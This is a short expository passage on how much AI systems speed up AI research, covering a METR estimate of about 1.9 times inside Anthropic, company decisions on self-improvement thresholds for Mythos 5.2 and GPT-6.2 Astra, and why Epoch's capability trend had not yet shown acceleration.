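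None of these figures directly measures how much faster research is going. If coding is half of the work and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole job goes only about 1.8 times as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz describes a report in which METR estimated the overall speedup inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. The estimate is for an internal model somewhat more capable than the one Anthropic released. Anthropic nevertheless decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's threshold for this kind of acceleration, and Mowshowitz strongly disagrees. He reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI made the opposite decision about GPT-6.2 Astra, its first released model to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

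A September 2026 paper led by Cunningham, a researcher at METR, concludes that the feedback loops are not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration. This is compatible with METR's estimate. Making research 1.9 times as fast is a large gain, but progress will keep accelerating only if that gain leads to further gains big enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the research.

If progress depended only on research speed, a lasting 1.9-fold speed-up would raise Epoch's trend from 14 points a year to about 27. The index had shown no comparable acceleration by September 2026. The speed-up may be too recent to have affected released models, or the supply of computing power may be limiting progress. Harder problems could also be using up much of the gain.
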